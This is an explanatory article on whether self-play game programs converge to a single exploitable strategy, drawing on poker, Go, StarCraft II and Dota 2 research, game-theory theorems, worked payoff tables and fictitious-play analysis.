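# Does a self-play agent settle on one strategy, and can people exploit it?

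## Self-play, strategies and exploitability

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies of itself, either the current version or earlier ones. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Arthur Samuel's checkers program and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used early forms of it. Since 2016, self-play has produced, or helped to produce, programs that beat the best human players at Go and leading professionals at poker and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise, but they also say that training may settle on strategies that are not the best available.

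A program trained through self-play has played only one kind of opponent, so it may have learned a single strategy that works well against itself. Someone who plays differently, or who watches it for long enough, might beat it.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the company DeepMind published in 2017, is the standard example. At its centre is a neural network with two outputs. For any position on the board, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At the start both outputs are close to noise, since the program has nothing but the rules. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, sets out the training as a loop:

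1. The program plays a game in which the same network chooses the moves for both sides. Before each move it looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, and it plays a move that this search favours.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores each position together with the move it chose there and the final result.
3. After 25,000 games, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the choices of the search, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
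4. The adjusted network takes over both sides of the board, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or just under 200 rounds. By then it was stronger than the original AlphaGo, whose developers had first trained it on 160,000 games by human experts.

The loop needs no human teacher because the rules determine whether each game was won or lost, and the search provides better moves to learn from. A move chosen after looking ahead is usually better than the network's first guess, and the network can learn to make that move without looking ahead. Plaat adds that a beginner who plays only masters loses every game and learns little, while a learner that plays a copy of itself always faces an opponent of equal strength. The problems therefore progress from easy to hard without anyone sorting them, which Plaat gives as the reason AlphaGo Zero needed days of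 training where AlphaGo had needed weeks or months.

Self-play does not require search. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler form in which the learner treats its opponent as part of the environment. In chess, for example, the program swaps the two sides' pieces in its description of the board, uses its own policy to choose the opponent's move, and then learns from the outcome as it would in a one-player task. With or without search, the training loop measures progress only against the program itself, so it doesn't test how the program fares against unfamiliar opponents.

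### Policy, strategy and style

A policy is a program's rule for choosing actions, which gives a probability to each available action in each situation. In game theory, a strategy is a plan that covers every situation the game can reach. A trained network is therefore a strategy in the form of a computer program, and for most purposes "policy" and "strategy" are interchangeable. Style is a looser term for the habits an observer would recognise, such as favourite openings, a preferred type of army, or a standard response to an early attack.

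"Settling on one strategy" can mean having a fixed strategy or having a narrow style of play. Once the developers freeze the network, the program has exactly one strategy in the game-theoretic sense, however varied its games look. That strategy may include deliberate chance, in which case game theorists call it a mixed strategy. For example, a poker program that bluffs with a certain hand one time in ten follows a fixed strategy, but its opponent still cannot tell whether it is bluffing this time. When people say that a program always plays the same way, they usually mean that it has a narrow style, which is a stronger claim and harder to test.

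### Best responses and exploitability

The games discussed here are zero-sum, which means one side's gain is the other side's loss. A best response to a strategy is one that scores the most against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The value of the game is the average score a player gets when both sides play an equilibrium.

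Exploitability is the amount by which a strategy falls short of that value against the worst possible opponent. Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for the average score of strategy *s* against strategy *t*, *v* for the value of the game, and BR(*s*) for the best response to *s*. Then, in the definition that Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, use:

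exploitability(*s*) = *v* − *u*(*s*, BR(*s*))

Suppose, for example, that a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and that a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent could always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
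| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

Always playing paper is the best response. Mixing the three replies cannot improve on it, because a mixture scores a weighted average of the figures in the last column. Neither side has an advantage, so the value of the game is 0 and the player's exploitability is 0.3 points a game. The only equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. Every reply to it scores 0 on average, so its exploitability is 0, but it also gains nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

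According to Murphy, self-play has been proven to end at such a safe point in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but in other games it can cycle. In the rock-paper-scissors runs of *GARIP* (2026), a paper on more stable training methods, plain self-play spirals outward and never settles.

The best response is very hard to compute in a large game. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10^17 game states, and a straightforward calculation would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues reorganised it so that 72 processors could finish in just over a day. Go, with some 10^172 possible states, is too large for any such calculation. Researchers therefore freeze the program under test, the victim, and train a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate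 Exploitability*, point out that fixing one player's policy makes finding a counter an ordinary single-learner problem. The amount the adversary wins is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so even if the adversary fails, a better one might succeed.

Ordinary competition results show none of this. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The gap between two ratings predicts the score of a match (a lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76%). Timbers and colleagues note that match results give only a relative ranking, which depends on who else is in the pool. Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of programs from a 2010 poker competition, in thousandths of a big blind per game (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). On this scale, a program that always folds loses 750, and a strong professional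 aims to win about 50. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat a rival called Hyperborean by only 3, but a perfect counter-strategy would win 300 from Rockhopper and 135 from Hyperborean.

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that resigns on the first move are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an adversary needs before it finds the counter, which is closer to what a human opponent would want to know.

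### Three claims in one question

The question of whether a self-play program settles on one strategy that people can exploit combines three claims: that training settles on one strategy, that this strategy has a counter, and that a person can find the counter and carry it out. One of these claims can be true without the next, as cases from poker and Go show.

Self-play can settle on a strategy that even a perfect opponent can barely exploit. Cepheus, a program for two-player limit hold'em, was trained through repeated play between two copies of an algorithm that shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better in hindsight. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that after 68.5 days of computation its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. If someone played the perfect counter to a strategy with an exploitability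 of 1 thousandth, at 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years, they would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of ending up behind. Cepheus nonetheless has visible habits. For example, when it acts first as the dealer, it merely matches the bet only 0.06% of the time, while some human players do so more often. Anyone could inspect these habits on a public website and play against them. Over about 3.5 million games the visitors lost overall, and even the best fifth of the regular players lost by 87 thousandths of a big blind per game. Many of those visitors were surely not experts, so the calculated exploitability, which covers every possible opponent, is better evidence.

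People can fail to exploit a strategy even when it has a large weakness. An earlier poker program, Polaris, narrowly beat human professionals in a 2008 match. Johanson and colleagues later calculated that its five component strategies were exploitable for between 227 and 264, more than four times what a strong professional hopes to win. The professionals needed to exploit only a small part of this weakness to win, but one close match is weak evidence of how much of it they had found, because luck in the cards also affects the result. Still, people are likely to win less than the calculated amount, because the calculation uses the complete strategy, whereas a person at the table sees only the hands that come up. Even for the least exploitable program they tested, Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an adversary without full knowledge of the strategy could win the calculated amount.

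People can also exploit weaknesses that have little to do with a narrow style of play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into a serious blunder over a large ring-shaped group of stones. Cataloguing KataGo's favourite openings would not have revealed this weakness. Human experts then learned the method and won with it unaided, which shows that people can carry out a counter that a computer found.

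### Four games

Most of the evidence comes from Go, chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2. The differences between these games affect both which strategies self-play can settle on and how a human opponent can respond. In Go and chess, two players take turns and see the whole board, and a person has time to work out a reply.

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army in real time, usually one against one. Players see only what their own units can see and must send scouts to learn the rest. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of its program for the game, StarCraft, like rock-paper-scissors, has no single best strategy. The later research paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reports that a typical game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. A human player may therefore know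 the right counter and still be too slow or clumsy to carry it out.

Dota 2 is also a real-time game with hidden information, but it sets two teams of five against each other, so a counter has to work for a whole team at once. Each player controls one character, or hero, from a choice of about a hundred. Games last 40 minutes on average, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). The company OpenAI began with a restricted one-against-one version, which its bot learned from scratch by self-play, according to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017). Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the bot's five-player successor, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months and defeated the reigning world champions on 13 April 2019.

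The Go programs and many of the chess programs search before each move, as AlphaGo Zero does in training, instead of simply playing the network's first choice. The number of positions they examine before a move is called the number of visits, and more visits make them stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as good as one of the hundred best players in Europe, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is already much stronger than any human. A win against such a program therefore means little unless we know how many visits it used.

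## When a player with one strategy can be beaten

In a game with hidden or simultaneous choices, a player who always plays the same way can lose to an opponent who knows which plan is coming, even if the plan is sensible. In chess, where both players see the whole position, a player who never varies loses nothing by it unless the play contains a mistake.

### Games with open information

In 1913, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a paper on chess containing what historians generally regard as the first formal theorem of game theory. He asked whether a position has an objective value, independent of how well anyone plays. His answer, now known as Zermelo's theorem, is that in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can guarantee at least a draw. The argument applies to any game between two opposed players that has no element of chance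 and a finite number of positions.

The usual modern proof works backwards. The rules fix the result, or value, of every final position. One move before the end, the player to move can pick the best available result, so that position has a value too. Repeating this step gives a value to every earlier position, back to the start. An optimal strategy chooses a move that preserves the value in each position. It needs no randomness and doesn't depend on the opponent's habits.

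Zermelo argued differently, and his argument had gaps. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) explain in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that he counted endless games as draws and cared mostly about how long a forced win could take. He claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because in a longer win some position would come up twice, and White could win sooner by playing the first time as he did the second. In 1927 the mathematician Dénes König objected that Black might not reply in the same way both times. Zermelo sent König a corrected proof, which König included in his own paper. Larson (2008) finds in *Introduction to Zermerlo’s 1913 and 1927b* that the 1913 argument for the theorem itself also lacked some steps. László Kalmár proved the theorem in 1928–29 for a wider class of games, including some with infinitely many positions. In his version the strategy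 depends only on the current position, so the player doesn't have to remember how the game got there.

An optimal chess program could be entirely predictable. Someone who had its code and knew every reply in advance could still get no more than the value of the game. A program that opens the same way every time has a narrow style, but in chess or Go this does not by itself make it exploitable. An opponent can exploit only mistakes, which are moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

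The theorem gives no practical way of finding the optimal strategy. Zermelo left open which side, if either, can force a win from the starting position in chess, and remarked that with an exact answer chess would "lose the character of a game". Researchers have since solved some smaller games, showing that perfect play leads to a draw in checkers and a win for the first player in Connect Four. In chess and Go, trained programs only approximate optimal play, so they make mistakes. A program that always makes the same move in the same position will repeat its mistakes, so an opponent who has beaten it once can win again by replaying the same moves. Choosing at random among equally good moves would make the replay harder, but someone who understood the mistake could still exploit it.

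### Hidden choices and mixed strategies

Working backwards fails when the players choose at the same moment, or when one cannot see what the other has done. In matching pennies, the simplest example, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Neither heads nor tails is the better move, but a player who always shows heads loses every time to an opponent who expects it.

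The mathematician John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the right random mixture always removes this danger. In the form that Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann’s Minimax Theorem* gives, the result covers any two-player zero-sum game in which each player has a finite list of strategies. Let *p* and *q* be the two players' mixed strategies, which are lists of probabilities, and let *u*(*p*, *q*) be the first player's average score. Then

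max over *p* of (min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*)) = min over *q* of (max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*)) = *v*

On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the opponent replies knowing it. In the middle, the opponent commits and the first player replies. The two values are equal, so a player with the right mixture loses nothing by revealing the probabilities, as long as the actual choice in each game stays hidden. In matching pennies, the right mixture is to show each side half the time. In chess, by Zermelo's theorem, it can be a single deterministic strategy.

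A fixed strategy can therefore be safe in a hidden-information game if it randomizes in the right proportions. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* that any single strategy in a non-transitive game can always be beaten by another. In rock-paper-scissors, this holds for a player who makes the same choice every time, but not for one who plays the equilibrium mixture, which no other strategy can beat on average.

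In matching pennies, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps to the equilibrium mixture may gain nothing from a weak opponent. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, point out that it is easy to avoid losing at the game but hard to take every chance to win. To win, a player must notice a pattern in the opponent's choices and depart from the equilibrium mixture to exploit it.

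### An example with three opening plans

In a hypothetical, simplified war game, both players secretly choose one of three openings. A rush attacks at once. Greed spends everything on the economy and builds no army at first, while defence prepares for an early attack. Rush beats greed by 1 point and defence beats rush by 1. Greed beats defence by only 0.5, because a stronger economy takes time to become an advantage. The table gives the score of the player on the left.

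| | Against rush | Against greed | Against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **Greed** | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| **Defence** | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |

*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines a symmetric zero-sum game as one in which swapping the players only reverses the sign of the score. The value of such a game is 0, as in rock-paper-scissors.

To find the safe mixture, suppose a player rushes with probability *r*, plays greed with probability *g* and defends with probability *d*. The opponent's possible replies then score, on average:

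- rush: *g* − *d*
- greed: 0.5*d* − *r*
- defence: *r* − 0.5*g*

The mixture is safe if none of these is above 0, which requires *g* ≤ *d* ≤ 2*r* ≤ *g*, so *g*, *d* and 2*r* must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the player must rush 20% of the time, play greed 40% and defend 40%.

Greed comes up twice as often as rush, even though it has the smallest winning margin, because the proportions depend on what the opponent could gain. A greedy opponent loses 1 point against a rush and gains half a point against defence, so one rush cancels the gains from two defences. If the player rushed more often, the opponent could gain by defending.

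A player who always opens with greed loses 1 point a game to an opponent who always rushes. The next table compares this habit with some others.

| Player's openings | Opponent's best reply | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|
| Always rush | Defence | 1 |
| Always greed | Rush | 1 |
| Always defence | Greed | 0.5 |
| A third of each | Defence | 0.17 |
| 20% rush, 50% greed, 30% defence | Rush | 0.2 |
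| 20% rush, 40% greed, 40% defence | Any | 0 |

A player who mildly prefers greed loses much less than one who plays it every time, though an opponent can slightly exploit even an equal split between the plans. A player who doesn't mix does best by always defending, which loses half a point to anyone who expects it.

A player who is always greedy can go a long time without losing points on average. Against an opponent who uses the 20/40/40 mixture, the greedy player loses 1 point in a fifth of the games and gains half a point in two-fifths, which averages exactly 0. Against an opponent who defends too often, the greedy player gains points on average. Only an opponent who notices the habit and starts to rush can exploit it. Rushing is risky against a human, who might switch to defence and win a point from every rush, but there is no such risk against a frozen program that never changes its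 plan.

Real strategies in StarCraft II are more complicated because players can scout. A program that usually opens greedily but builds an army as soon as its scout sees a rush is not playing pure greed. To exploit it, an opponent would have to hide the rush or attack before the scout arrives. An observer who sees the same opening in every game therefore can't conclude that some strategy reliably beats the program, because the opening's safety depends on how the program responds to what its scout finds.

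### Skill and cycles

The three-plan game leaves out skill. In most real games, some players beat others because they are better, whatever plan either of them chooses. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the results of any symmetric zero-sum game split into a part due to general strength and a part due to match-ups:

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*) + *c*(*v*, *w*)

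Here *φ*(*v*, *w*) is the result of player *v* against player *w*, and *f*(*v*) is *v*'s average result against the population of players, which works as a rating. The transitive part is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic part, *c*(*v*, *w*), is the rest of the result. Each player's cyclic part averages to zero across the population, so a player who does better than the ratings predict against some opponents must do worse than predicted against others.

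If the cyclic part is zero everywhere, the player with the highest rating beats everyone else and no lower-rated player can have a special counter. If all the ratings are equal, only the match-ups matter, as in rock-paper-scissors. The three-plan game has a little of each. With equal numbers of players using each plan, the average results are 0 for rush, −0.17 for greed and +0.17 for defence, and the results split as follows:

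| Match-up | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush against greed | +1 | +0.17 | +0.83 |
| Greed against defence | +0.5 | −0.33 | +0.83 |
| Defence against rush | +1 | +0.17 | +0.83 |

Based on the ratings alone, defence should beat greed by 0.33, but it loses by 0.5. Removing the effect of the ratings leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a winning margin of 0.83.

The split also depends on who is in the population. If 20% of the players rush, 40% play greed and 40% defend, every plan averages 0 and the whole game is cyclic, even though the rules are the same. A game can therefore be called "mostly transitive" only for a particular set of players.

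Elo predictions use only the gap between two ratings, which assumes that there are no cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) show in *Pick Your Battles* that without cycles, a small change that improves a program against one opponent will not make it worse against any other, so it hardly matters which opponent it trains against. When there are cycles, training against rock makes a program more like paper and therefore weaker against scissors.

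Superior skill can protect a predictable player. Suppose the greedy player in the example also controls units better than the opponent, and this advantage is worth 1.2 points a game. A rush would normally win by 1 point, but now it loses by 0.2, even though it is still the best reply. A person who has worked out the right counter to a program may lose for the same reason. But a player who is much weaker overall can still win with a counter, as the Go adversary did against KataGo.

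### The spinning top

How much the cyclic part matters may depend on how good the players are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because many styles beat one another in circles. Near the tip these circles shrink, and results depend mostly on skill.

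Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea on nine games. Eight were small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and 3×3 and 4×4 Go. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 deterministic strategies that behave differently, so the researchers took a sample, using standard search programs to generate 2,000 strategies for each game. Most of these searched between zero and nine moves ahead and played at random if that didn't settle the game. Others ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games before each move. Each setting came in 50 versions with different random seeds, so that players of similar strength would behave differently. 900 of the strategies were designed to lose. Every pair played twice, once with each side moving first. After the researchers removed duplicates, an average of about 1,000 strategies per game remained.

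The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which the researchers used the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's training instead of generating strategies.

The researchers measured cycling in two ways. The direct way was to count circles of three strategies, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They built a matrix with a 1 wherever the row strategy beats the column strategy and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal of this matrix's cube gives the number of such circles through each strategy. In the three-plan game, each plan lies on one circle. They did not count longer circles because the computation quickly becomes intractable.

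The other measure, called Nash clustering, sorts the strategies by level. It first finds an equilibrium mixture for the full table of results, and the strategies in this mixture form the top cluster. It then removes them and repeats the process on the rest until none are left. If a cluster has one member, a single strategy is enough at that level, while in a large cluster a player would have to mix many strategies to be safe. Rush, greed and defence would all fall into one cluster.

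In all nine games, the clusters were small among the weakest strategies, largest in the middle and small again among the strongest. The top clusters didn't always shrink to a single strategy. In 3×3 Go some variety remained, which Czarnecki and colleagues attribute partly to the symmetries of the board. Their method may also exaggerate this variety, because it picks the most spread-out equilibrium when there are several. Researchers have also measured non-transitivity in games between human chess players.

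The eight board games all have open information, and Zermelo's theorem guarantees that such games have an unbeatable deterministic strategy, so a narrow tip is expected. Games with hidden or simultaneous choices are a harder test, and two of them had no narrow tip. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as the strategies got stronger. Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, showed a similar pattern. This agrees with the minimax theorem, since the strongest players of such games still need to mix strategies.

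StarCraft II also hides information and showed the spinning-top shape, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that the agents came from AlphaStar's own training, so the shape describes that group of agents and not necessarily the game. For example, the narrow bottom probably comes from the order of training. Later agents trained to beat earlier ones, which had no chance to learn a defence, so the earliest agents lose to almost all the others.

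Czarnecki and colleagues treat trained networks as deterministic strategies, on the grounds that networks become almost deterministic as training goes on. Being almost deterministic does no harm by itself in Go. In a game like the three-plan example, an almost deterministic network would be nearly as easy to exploit as the player who always opens with greed.

In Go, the middle of the top contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, which Czarnecki and colleagues prove by describing how to build them. Each strategy fills the 180 points on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. After 360 moves, each strategy decodes the other's number and looks up in a fixed table which of them should resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one huge circle. No sensible player would use such a strategy, and these circles pose little danger to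 a strong program. They are a problem for training, though, because a program can keep beating its latest opponent and go round a circle without getting any better.

### How many opponents training needs

One way to escape a circle is to train against several strategies at once. Czarnecki and colleagues analyse this for an idealised game whose strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so circles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a fixed number of strategies and at each step replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats all the current ones.

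In the three-plan game, a population of one would cycle forever: rush replaces greed, defence replaces rush, and greed replaces defence. If the population contains all three plans, none of them beats every member, so only a strategy from a higher layer can enter. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that once one member is above the widest layer, training reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the highest layer it has reached. If all the members are still below the widest layer, the population has to be as large as that layer. Simple self-play, which has a population of one, is enough when the game has no cycles.

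They also ran a simplified form of training on the tables of results from their games. It started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with a strategy that beat the population on average. If several strategies qualified, it took the weakest, to avoid making progress look too easy. In every real game, small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Larger ones got further before getting stuck, and above a critical size almost all of them reached the best strategies. In an artificial game made up only of cycles, no population was large enough to do so.

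Each step of this experiment picked a strategy from a finished table, without training a neural network. The proof is hard to apply directly because finding the size of the widest layer would mean working through the entire game. Together, the experiment and the proof give a reason to train against varied opponents, but they don't establish how many a program for Go or StarCraft II would need. A program that starts at a high level, for example because it uses search or has first learned from human games, should need fewer, since the circles are smaller at that level.

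### Rare counters

A sample of about a thousand strategies can show the general shape of a game but can easily miss a rare counter. The search programs in the board-game samples played to win or lose in general, and none had trained to beat one particular opponent, so the samples were very unlikely to include a specialist like the Go adversary.

Leaving out a single strategy can greatly change which players rank at the top. Suppose a table contains only a champion and an amateur, and the champion always wins. Nash clustering puts the champion alone at the top. Now add a specialist that always beats the champion but always loses to the amateur. The three form a cycle, the equilibrium uses each of them a third of the time, and all three belong to the top cluster. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude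 that paper is better. They argue that, without further assumptions about the game, a finite set of players does not support strong conclusions about all possible players.

Czarnecki and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on sampling. They invented a small game with only 161 deterministic strategies, examined all of them, and found the spinning-top shape. For tic-tac-toe, they calculated the minimum length of circle that their proof guarantees among players who look a given number of moves ahead. This minimum fell quickly as the players looked further, but longer circles could still exist among strong players. Neither result rules out a rare counter to a strong program in a full-sized game.

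The same limit applies to tests of a single program, since an adversary's winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Garnelo and colleagues recommend testing against opponents with varied strategies, because one of them is then more likely to come close to the best response.

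## Where self-play settles: theory and small games

Self-play training can reach an equilibrium, cycle through strategies for as long as it runs, or stop at a local equilibrium, a strategy that loses to a very different strategy but not to any similar one. This matters because developers usually deploy whatever agent they have when training stops. An agent at an equilibrium can't be exploited. An agent taken from a cycle can be beaten by a strategy that a little more training would have found, while an agent at a local equilibrium can be beaten by one that more training of the same kind would probably miss.

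### Answering only the last agent

Suppose each new agent in rock-paper-scissors is a best response to the one before it. If the first agent always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new agent wins all its games against its predecessor, so training appears to make steady progress, although the fourth agent is identical to the first. Whichever agent the developers deploy has an exploitability of 1, the highest the game allows.

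Most training programs take small steps instead of jumping to a best response, but small steps can cycle too. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, study a family of methods that keep a running total of what each action would have earned and shift probability smoothly towards the actions with the highest totals. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, the policy almost always keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. Training moves and reshapes a small set of starting policies, but the set's volume never shrinks in the coordinates used in the proof, so the policies cannot all converge to the equilibrium.

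Earlier work had proved this for games in which players each make one choice at the same time, and Perolat and colleagues extended it to games with several moves and hidden information. The cycling comes from the need to randomize, and the same methods converge in some games with a deterministic equilibrium.

### Answering all past play

The mathematician George Brown proposed a different rule, fictitious play, in a 1949 RAND Corporation report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, and published it more widely in 1951. Each player tracks how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. Brown had the players update their records in turn, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, but most later authors have them update at the same time.

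In self-play both sides are the same agent, so one record of past choices serves for both. If the agent opens with rock, paper scores best against that record, so it plays paper next. Against one rock and one paper, paper scores 1 in total, scissors 0 and rock −1, so it plays paper again. Paper and scissors then tie on 1, and because this agent keeps its current choice in a tie, it plays paper a third time. Scissors now leads paper by 2 to 1, and the agent switches. The next table continues the calculation. Its last column gives the exploitability of the average strategy, which makes each choice as often as it appears in the record.

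| Games | Choice | Record so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 11–19 | Rock | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| 20–31 | Paper | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
| 32–46 | Scissors | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 |

The agent's average strategy gets steadily harder to exploit, but the agent keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors, repeating each choice for longer and longer runs. By the millionth game, the average strategy would lose only about 0.0008 points a game to a perfect opponent. But the current agent makes the same choice almost 2,450 times in a row, and would lose every one of those games to an opponent who had noticed. (If the agent switched at every tie, the runs would stay three games long, but it would still never stop cycling.) As Berger explains, the choices in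 fictitious play can stop changing only at an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice, and rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the score guaranteed by the players' average strategies approaches the value of the game in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. Her proof compares two running totals: what the first player's best action would have earned against the second player's past actions, and what the second player's best action would have conceded against the first player's. The gap between these totals, divided by the number of games played, measures how far the average strategies are from equilibrium.

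The proof starts with small games and extends the result to larger ones. If some action is never a best response during a long stretch of play, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, where the gap is already known to grow slowly. If every action is a best response at some point in the stretch, the totals cannot be far apart, because each game changes them by only a limited amount. In both cases, the gap grows more slowly than the number of games.

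Convergence can still be very slow. In rock-paper-scissors, halving the exploitability of the average strategy takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in every zero-sum game. An early counterexample relied on breaking ties in the worst possible way, but Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and still needs eight times as many rounds to halve exploitability. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the factor by which the number of rounds grows has no upper limit across games. It is 16 in one of their games, which has 20 actions, and 256 in another, which has 76.

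The average may also never settle on a single strategy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in some games with many equilibria, the average approaches the set of equilibria but keeps moving, however the players break ties. This does no harm, because every equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees the value of the game. Robinson's result does not hold in general outside zero-sum games. Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the averages keep cycling.

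Developers could deploy the average by saving every version of an agent and picking one at random before each game. Putting the average into a single neural network is harder, because averaging the numbers inside two networks does not average their behaviour. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Johannes Heinrich and colleagues with fictitious self-play, which adapts fictitious play to games with several moves. The neural version trains one network to find best responses and another to imitate the best responses found so far. According to Perolat and colleagues, this version stores two data sets, one 600 times and the other 2,000 times the size of the game. AlphaStar used a variant, prioritised fictitious self-play, that picks difficult past opponents more often. In most deep-learning projects, though, developers keep only the last network, so a guarantee about the average doesn't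 apply to the agent they deploy.

### Local equilibria

In a game with one simultaneous choice, such as rock-paper-scissors, a local equilibrium is always a full equilibrium. The score changes in a straight line as a player moves probability from one choice to another, so if a small shift doesn't help, a large one won't either. In a game with several moves, improving a plan may require two changes that help only when made together, so a local equilibrium may not be a full one.

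Suppose that, against the current policy, a player who hides an army loses 1 point, but gains 1 point if they follow it with an ambush. An agent hides an army with probability *p* and, after hiding one, ambushes with probability *q*. Hiding then changes its average score by *p* × (2*q* − 1). If both probabilities are 1%, the agent loses about 0.01 points a game, so training makes hiding rarer. Ambushing more often after hiding would raise the agent's score, but only slightly because it rarely hides, and this incentive shrinks to zero as *p* does. The agent settles on never hiding, although it would gain 1 point a game if it always hid and always ambushed.

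The agent trains against a copy of itself with the same habit, so it never faces an ambush and gets no practice defending against one. More games of the same kind would not change this. A person who tried an ambush could find a weakness.

### Why play becomes narrower

A reward for winning does not directly reward variety. If two openings win equally often, an agent that uses only one scores as much as an agent that uses both. If one opening wins slightly more often against the current opponent, the agent scores most by using it every time.

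Even when an equilibrium requires a mixture, the reward alone does not keep a player mixing. In the three-plan war game, a player facing the safe 20/40/40 mixture could drop two of the plans and lose nothing unless the opponent adapted.

Training also tends to concentrate probability on actions that already work. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that did better than average, but the agent has to try an action before it can learn that it is good. If a policy chooses between two actions, the average size of the correction in the standard set-up is proportional to the product of their probabilities. This product is 0.25 if the actions are equally likely and 0.0099 if the better one comes up 1% of the time, so learning is about 25 times slower in the second case. A few unlucky games can make the better action even rarer.

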